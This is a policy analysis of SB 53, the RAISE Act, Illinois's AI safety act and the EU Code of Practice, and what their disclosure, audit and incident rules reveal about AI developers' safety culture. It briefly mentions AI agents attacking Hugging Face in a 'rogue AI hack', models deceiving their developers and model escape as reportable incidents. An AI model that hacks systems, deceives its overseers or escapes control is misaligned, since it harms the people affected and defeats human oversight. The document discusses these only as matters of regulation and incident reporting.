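SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned a study to guide later legislation. That study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules.

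### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so Alphabet's revenue counts toward Google DeepMind's total.

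Most of the duties, and the fines of up to $1 million, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

The computing threshold is a rough guide to danger. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The revenue threshold also misses some developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would avoid most of the duties, however capable its model was.

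Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers the law covers, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify them. Only the Legislature can make those updates. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

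### What the public receives

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. Three are closely related to safety culture: how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law does not prescribe how developers must do these things. A developer could comply by writing that a committee of senior managers reviews the risks before each release, without revealing who sits on the committee or whether it has ever delayed a release.

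The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on 2025, when xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote important passages without a clear public reason. But SB 53 does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. Anthropic called its May 2025 change to a security standard minor, and a developer that considers a change minor can decide that it doesn't have to explain it publicly.

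A developer could also release a model during the thirty days it has to publish a changed rule. For example, it could relax a testing rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new rule on 31 March. Readers who knew all three dates would have fairly good evidence that the company had changed the rule to suit the release, but the law does not expressly require the company to publish the date of the change.

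Frontier developers must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework.

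The item on outside evaluators is useful even though a large developer may use none, because the developer then has to disclose that. Before SB 53, readers who found no mention of outside testing could not tell whether none had been done or the company had left it out.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company that gives a model only to its own staff therefore does not have to publish a report on it, so the public may learn nothing about a developer's most capable model while its employees are using it.

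### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

Large frontier developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to OES in writing.

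Late amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

OES can compare the risk assessment summaries from all the large developers, which no journalist or academic can do. It might notice, for example, that one company assesses a model before staff start using it and another does so two months afterwards. That would be a good sign of which company lets safety work delay its research. However, the law only requires companies to summarize the assessments they have made, so OES may not learn about a risk that nobody at the company assessed.

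Developers must also report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the threshold for reporting is high. Developers do not have to report most near misses, because reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, apart from one category for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

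An incident report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The form has no questions about whether an employee had warned about the problem or a manager had shortened a test. OES would have to find that out another way, and SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect a company or question its staff. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES has to review only the reports from developers.

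Starting in 2027, OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both contain only anonymised totals. If OES counts three incidents in a year, readers will not know whether three developers had one each or one developer had all three. A total can show whether the industry reports more incidents than the year before, but it is almost useless for judging a particular company.

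### Redactions and secrecy

Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The reasons a company gives for its redactions can be informative. A company can easily justify hiding the details of a test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons. It would have more trouble explaining why the title of the executive who can stop a release is a trade secret. But a company rarely needs a redaction to hide something embarrassing, because SB 53 asks mostly for descriptions and summaries, and the company can leave the matter out of those.

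Whistleblowers' reports and the filings to OES are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and citizens use to request government documents. OES must also restrict reports on internal use to staff who need to know. After considering the risks to security and trade secrets, OES or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that allows this does not mention reports on internal use.

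| Recipient | What SB 53 provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework | Permanently online, with a review at least once a year |
| Public | Changed framework and justification | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Public | Transparency report | At or before a model's release |
| OES | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery |
| OES | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule |
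| Legislature and governor | Anonymised totals of incidents and whistleblower reports | Once a year from 2027 |

### Does disclosure make culture visible?

The case for SB 53 as a source of evidence about safety culture can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The law compels developers to publish documents about safety.
2. Those documents differ between companies with strong and weak cultures.
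3. The state can punish false statements and breaches of the framework.
4. Outsiders can detect false statements and breaches.

If all four are true, a company with a weak safety culture has to either reveal it in its documents or risk a penalty for hiding it.

The law requires large frontier developers to publish certain documents, so readers no longer depend on a company's willingness to share them. But it requires little disclosure about how people inside a company behave. A developer does not have to publish how often its safety staff objected to a release, how many tests it postponed, or how much computing power its safety teams received.

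It is less certain that the documents differ with culture. SB 53 sets no minimum quality, and companies can borrow much of a framework from a template or a competitor. The threat of a fine also changes what they write. A company can be fined if it promises to finish every dangerous-capability test before release and doesn't, but it runs little risk of a fine if it only promises to "consider" the results. Its lawyers will probably prefer the second wording even if its managers intend to finish the tests.

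The table shows how this could change the strength of the firm promise as evidence. All its figures are invented, and it starts from the same estimate as before, a 30% chance of a weak culture.

| | Strong cultures that make the promise | Weak cultures that make the promise | Chance of a weak culture if the promise is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70% | 20% | 11% | 53% |
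| Penalty for breaking it | 35% | 5% | 6% | 39% |

A penalty makes the promise more convincing because few careless companies will risk making it. But the share of companies that make it also falls, from 55% to 26%, and its absence is weaker evidence of carelessness because many careful companies now avoid it too. Readers should therefore give a firm promise more credit than before 2026 and be slower to condemn a vague one.

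The state can punish false statements and breaches, within limits. A large frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose two developers announce that their models cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and both are wrong. One spent weeks testing with the best available methods, so the exception should protect it. The other tested for an afternoon. Its managers may sincerely believe what they wrote, but a court could find that belief unreasonable. A lawsuit could therefore depend on how hard the company had looked for danger, which is a sign of its safety culture. The exception is sensible, because without it companies would have a reason to avoid clear statements about risk. It does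 not cover breaches of the framework, so a company that skipped a required test by honest mistake would still have broken the law.

The fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can face it. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $20 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a week early, and the state has a one in ten chance of finding out. The expected fine is at most $100,000. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, so several skipped tests could lead to several fines, but only the Attorney General can sue for them. A company might worry more about the publicity than the fines.

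The argument is weakest on detection. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is largely right, although some kinds of breach are harder to detect than others.

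| Breach | Who could notice it |
|---|---|
| A large developer publishes no framework | Anyone who knows that the law covers the company |
| A new model has no transparency report | Anyone |
| The framework changes without a justification | Anyone with a copy of the old version |
| A transparency report omits a test that the framework requires | A careful reader, if the framework is specific |
| Staff cut short a test that the report describes as complete | Employees, or an auditor with internal records |
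| A summary for OES leaves out a serious internal risk | Employees |
| The company does not report an incident | Employees, and sometimes the victims |

The first four breaches concern paperwork, so a company with a weak safety culture could avoid all of them if it had a competent legal department. The others would be much better evidence of how the company treats safety under pressure, but discovering them depends on an employee who is willing to speak. The duty to keep unredacted documents for five years may help an investigator who already has a reason to look.

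The argument therefore applies to a company that neglects its public duties, but not to one that publishes good documents and ignores them. Even so, SB 53 makes an employee's tip more useful. Before 2026, an employee who reported that a developer had skipped a promised test might have exposed only a broken voluntary commitment. Now the same tip describes a violation of state law, and the Attorney General can check it against what the developer published.

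*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, since the test could be obsolete within a year, but it is a weaker reason not to check whether a company ran the tests it chose for itself.

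### The first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Ten months after the law took effect, a developer whose framework gave little detail could still argue that nobody had settled how much was enough.

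Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's objection is partly about something different, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. California can punish a false claim once it has evidence, but SB 53 gives no official the routine job of checking claims against a company's internal records. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

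The guide's writers know the subject firsthand. One has since joined OES and another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Their experience makes the guide more useful, but given these ties, readers may want a second opinion on how well the state or the companies have done.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules led to a public dispute after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state considered the attack to fall short of the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, argued that Newsom should have accepted the original, stricter bill.

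In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is a mildly good sign, but OpenAI gave up little by making it just after an embarrassing incident, when stricter rules were likely anyway. OpenAI would provide better evidence by supporting a specific amendment that would have required it to report the July attack, and by continuing to support it once lawmakers began to negotiate.

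Outsiders should be careful about drawing conclusions from the number of enforcement cases under SB 53. A lawsuit becomes public when the Attorney General files it, but the law does not require the office to disclose an investigation that ends in a warning or a private agreement. A year with few lawsuits could mean that developers complied, that officials corrected problems quietly, or that nobody detected the violations.

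California has also begun to build a system of auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent organisations to audit AI companies. If someone later sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not settle it. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems to register from 2029 and meet standards of independence. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

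On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by 16 November what to do about mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

### What New York and Illinois add

Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring audits but then dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. New York's lawmakers removed the requirement in their original bill after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept its own.

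| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Register of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Annual disclosure statement and a public list |
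| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The RAISE Act specifically allows the department to consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could, for example, consider requiring developers to report how often they granted exceptions to their own safety rules. California would probably need a new law to require this. Developers will also pay a levy to fund New York's office, so it should not have to compete with other state services for its whole budget.

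Illinois's law goes furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer and most of its publication duties match California's. Fines rise to $3 million after a first violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois will also have a public list of large developers, whereas Californians now have to guess which companies qualify.

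The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year, with expertise in frontier model safety, to check whether they have met their publication duties and followed their own frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

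Two parts of the audit report could provide evidence about safety culture. First, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and explain the rationale for it. This could show whether a company skipped a test because the equipment failed or because it wanted to meet a launch date, which readers can rarely tell from California's documents. Second, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out the rules and given them enough power to do so. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

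In the terms used earlier for audits, this is a compliance check with some elements of an organisational assessment. It has several weaknesses:

- A company with a vague framework can pass easily, because the auditor measures it against its own promises.
- The act gives auditors access to materials but no express right to interview staff, who may be the only people who know why a test ended early.
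- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.
- The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General may also see only a redacted report.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that no infrastructure exists anywhere to carry out such audits credibly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues likewise judged that only the lowest of their assurance levels was achievable. But some of the audit work in Illinois is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe. An ordinary auditor could check whether a company published its reports on time and whether it approved a release before or after the tests had ended. The objection is stronger for the assessment of internal controls, which requires people who understand both frontier AI and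 how organisations fail. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the first reports may well be uneven.

Illinois's audits could help observers elsewhere, since anyone can read a report on a company's website. If a report showed that a developer had ignored its framework, California officials would have a reason to investigate under SB 53.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework and preempt existing and future state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute,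 so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Congress had not passed such a framework by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. In mid-November, Moses still listed SB 53 among California's current laws and noted that the Justice Department's task force was targeting the state's AI legislation.

OpenAI has proposed a compromise that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism." Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The effect would depend on which provisions Congress copied, but developers would have one set of rules, which is reasonable to want when California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

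The state laws make some room for federal rules. OES can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if it is at least substantially equivalent. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for companies that sell models to the military. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. If Congress preempted the state laws without requiring audits, outsiders would again have to rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves.

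## What the EU Code of Practice reveals, and to whom

Unlike SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice explicitly mentions culture. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to its official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

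### Measure 8.3 and its seven indicators

Measure 8.3 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. This standard is weaker than the IAEA's definition, which makes safety an overriding priority. A manager who hears a tester's objection, considers it and releases the model anyway could fairly call that decision balanced.

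The measure lists seven examples of indicators. The table sorts them by who can observe them without a special request.

| Indicator | Who can observe it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | Employees; directors in part | Speeches and interviews, but not what leaders tell staff |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Employees; directors and auditors who attend the meetings | Nothing, unless someone talks |
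| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Employees; directors and auditors who see pay and promotion records | Reporting lines, if the framework gives them |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | Directors and whoever ran the survey | Results, if the company publishes them |
| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports | Staff who handle the reports; directors; each reporter in their own case | Totals, if the company publishes them |
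| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Employees | The policy, if it is on the company's website |
| Nobody retaliates against people who inform the authorities | The person concerned and their managers | A dispute, if the person goes to court or the press |

Six of the seven indicators concern facts inside the company. The seventh, on the whistleblower policy, is only a partial exception, because a company can meet it by posting the policy on a site that only its workers can open.

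The indicators also differ in how easily a careless company could produce them. A chief executive can simply email the safety framework to all staff and cite that as tone from the top. It is harder to produce an anonymous survey in which staff say they feel comfortable objecting, although a low response rate can make the result look better than it is. The indicator on reporting channels is well chosen because active use counts as healthy, so a company cannot present a lack of reports as proof that all is well.

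The indicator on retaliation is unusually broad. It includes negative evaluations and hostile work environments as well as dismissal. It also covers anyone who learned of a systemic risk through work for the company, apparently including contractors, even if no law was broken. SB 53 protects far fewer people. But the indicator is an example in a voluntary code, so a contractor who lost work after contacting the authorities could not sue under it.

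### What signatories must report and what they must keep

Signatories do not have to send the AI Office regular figures on any of the seven indicators, but their frameworks must contain a high-level description of their measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under the chapter's glossary, these mitigations include governance commitments, among them the one containing Measure 8.3. A framework should therefore mention risk culture somewhere, though one general sentence might be enough.

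Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of their risk management, so that they can prove to the AI Office that they follow the Code. By the same glossary definition, this includes their measures on culture. They don't have to compile this evidence until the AI Office requests it. If a survey found that half the testers were afraid to object, the AI Office would probably not hear of it without asking.

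Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least once a year while they have a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think something is badly wrong. The assessment must cover every instance in which the company did not follow its framework, and why. This could be the best evidence of safety culture that the Code creates, because it might show, for example, that staff skipped a test to meet a launch date. However, the chapter does not expressly require companies to send the assessment to the AI Office, which may have to request it as well.

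Signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted text of an updated framework within five business days of approving the update, with the date and an explanation of how and why the text changed. SB 53 allows 30 days for publication, which gives a developer much more time to release a model under a relaxed rule before outsiders learn of the change.

### Model Reports

A signatory uses a Model Report to explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

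Most of a Model Report is technical, but some of it relates to safety culture. The company has to describe how it decided to proceed, whether and how outside evaluators' findings influenced that decision, and what access and other resources its testers received. The chapter counts time among these resources and gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and test methods. If a report showed that testers had only five days, the AI Office could ask why. Lawsuits accusing OpenAI of compressing months of GPT-4o testing into a week began to appear more than a year after the model's release. Under the Code, a regulator could learn of such a schedule within weeks.

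The company writes the report, so it could describe a rushed test in reassuring terms. The chapter makes this somewhat harder by requiring the company to include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must supply many more samples if the AI Office asks. The company can also arrange for outside evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, which would give the AI Office a second source.

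Signatories must update a report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident or a near miss. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. Each update must explain what changed and why. Over a few years, the AI Office could see which companies revise their risk estimates after bad news and which only offer reassurance.

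The duty to report begins when a company places a model on the market. A model that only staff use does not need a Model Report. But the report on a released model must describe how the company has already used it, including to develop or test other models. California's OES is therefore likely to learn of risks from internal use before the AI Office does.

### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The chapter does not require it to explain how the company decided to release the model or how much time the testers had.

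Companies initially judge what is necessary, and the measure sets no deadline. A company may also omit the summary of a Model Report if the model is similarly safe to or safer than one it has already assessed. If there is no summary, readers cannot tell whether the company used this exception, judged publication unnecessary or neglected its duty.

The Code adds little to what the public knows about the largest American developers, because California's SB 53 already requires them to publish their frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. It may add more about a company whose model exceeds the EU's computing threshold but not California's.

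### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The chapter's example of a suitable search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. A company that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report. Evaluators cannot depend on the company financially. METR should meet this condition because it takes no money from AI companies, but a consultancy that earns most of its income from one developer probably would not.

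After release, signatories normally have to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. As long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data, signatories may not retaliate against them for their tests or findings. Signatories also may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing them would materially increase the risk.

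These rules concern tests of models, so evaluators would not normally interview staff or read internal messages. But how a company treats an evaluator who reports problems is a sign of its culture that, unlike most, an outsider sees directly. An evaluator who lost access after a critical report could tell the AI Office and the public. The limit on delays also gives evaluators more freedom than the three reviewers had at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company could redact most non-public information.

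### Incident reports

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. They run from the day the company learns that its model was, or may have been, involved.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
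| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. California's incident form requires neither the analysis nor the patterns. Under the chapter, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives lawyers one less reason to delay it.

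Punctual reports are weak evidence of a strong safety culture, because the deadline runs from when the company notices an incident, and a company that monitors its models badly may notice late. If an attack began on 1 March and the company noticed it on 20 March, a report on 25 March would meet the five-day deadline even though the company had missed the attack for 19 days. The initial report must include the date the incident began, so the AI Office can calculate this delay if it knows when the company noticed. It would then have to find out whether the monitoring team had too few staff or the attack was very hard to detect.

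### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Most of what the AI Office learns about a company's culture will therefore stay inside the AI Office, even when it is unflattering.

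Employees who give the Commission evidence may not stay anonymous to the developer's outside lawyers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer that receives preliminary findings in a case that could end in a fine can ask to see the Commission's file. A few of its outside lawyers and experts then normally see all the documents without redactions, but they are not allowed to share the contents with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied it. An employee who had sent in a manager's messages might have to rely on that exception. The procedure is a reasonable way to protect the company's right to defend itself, but it may not reassure a frightened employee.

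### What the AI Office can demand since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Under the July regulation, evaluators can have at least as much access to a model as the developer's own employees, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity.

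Evaluators with access to a model can learn about the company's safety culture as well as the model. If they repeat a company's test with standard techniques and find a dangerous ability that the company missed, they have a reason to ask how hard its testers tried. But neither article gives the AI Office an express right to question staff or search offices, which a nuclear plant inspector would expect to have.

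The penalties are much larger than California's. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. The developer in the earlier example, which could earn $20 million by skipping a test with a one in ten chance of discovery, faced an expected fine of at most $100,000 in California. If its turnover were $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million and the expected fine up to $60 million, three times the gain. The Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and a proportionate fine would probably be far below the maximum. The Commission can also order a model off the market, and in urgent cases it can block one before opening formal proceedings.

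The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

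The EU AI Office has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Safety unit, and a report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. With so few staff, the office will probably, and rightly, read test results for biological weapons before it reads staff surveys.

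### Who signed, and what happens to those that did not

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index were therefore bound by the safety chapter. The other four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai, were not on the list.

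Signing the code is weak evidence of a strong safety culture. xAI signed the safety chapter and still received an F for governance and accountability in the index. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. A refusal is also inconclusive, because a company can object to the drafting of a code and still test its models carefully, though readers would then expect it to describe its own methods in detail.

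Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they are expected to report their safety measures and explain how these satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when setting fines. A signatory can leave at any time. If a company left shortly after the AI Office asked about its testing, the timing would be a fairly bad sign, but the public would know only that the company had left.

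### Risk culture in the signatories' frameworks

The frameworks that signatories publish differ widely in their treatment of risk culture. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks did far better on culture than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. These scores date from 2025, when the Commission was still giving signatories time to implement the Code, so later versions may deserve higher scores. NVIDIA's framework scored highest on "strong risk culture", but the company is not listed as a signatory.

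Anthropic's promises match the indicators in Measure 8.3 most closely. For example, it promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, which gives staff a chance to challenge a decision. OpenAI covers reporting and retaliation in a separate policy, so a low score for its framework understates what it has written about them. xAI's framework mentions a possible survey of employees, but the survey would be about future AI developments, while the Code's indicator is whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

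These passages describe what the companies intend to do. The public would learn more from results, such as a survey's response rate or the share of internal reports that led to a change. Signatories may give the AI Office more detail in their unredacted frameworks, but the Code doesn't require them to include such figures.

Some frameworks also contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something unsafe. The clause states directly when the company will put competition ahead of safety, so it may reveal more than a paragraph headed "risk culture". CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office insisted that companies use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate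 safeguards. The report does not mention risk culture among the topics.

### Whether it helps to name culture

The best argument for Measure 8.3 is that it gives the AI Office grounds to ask signatories about their risk culture. The Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, although the seven indicators are optional. A signatory that relies on the Code to prove its compliance would struggle to argue that the AI Office has no legitimate interest in its staff survey. California's OES has no comparable provision to cite.

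However, a commitment with voluntary examples may produce little more than standard phrases. The chapter does not define "healthy", and a company can choose the indicators on which it looks good. METR's public template already supplies a section on "a healthy risk culture". The Code could have required companies to report numbers, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final text. Numbers would have caused other problems, since managers who must report the share of staff complaints they have resolved can start closing complaints early.

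Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Published frameworks will probably converge on similar wording, which readers should give little weight. A company can rely much less on standard phrases when it has to answer a specific question and faces a fine for a misleading reply. The AI Office could ask every signatory how often a safety concern had delayed a release in the past two years, how long each delay lasted, and who made the decision. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions, so a company that said it had no records would be admitting a breach of the Code.

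The legal basis for such questions is weaker than it looks. The Commission can request only what it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act, and the act's obligations for these models do not mention culture. A company that had not signed the code could argue that a survey of its staff was not strictly necessary. A signatory would have a weaker case, though it might still refuse to hand over individual employees' comments. The AI Office would have a stronger legal basis if it tied its questions to a particular test or release, and it would probably get more informative answers.

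## How the agent break-ins of summer 2026 tested both laws

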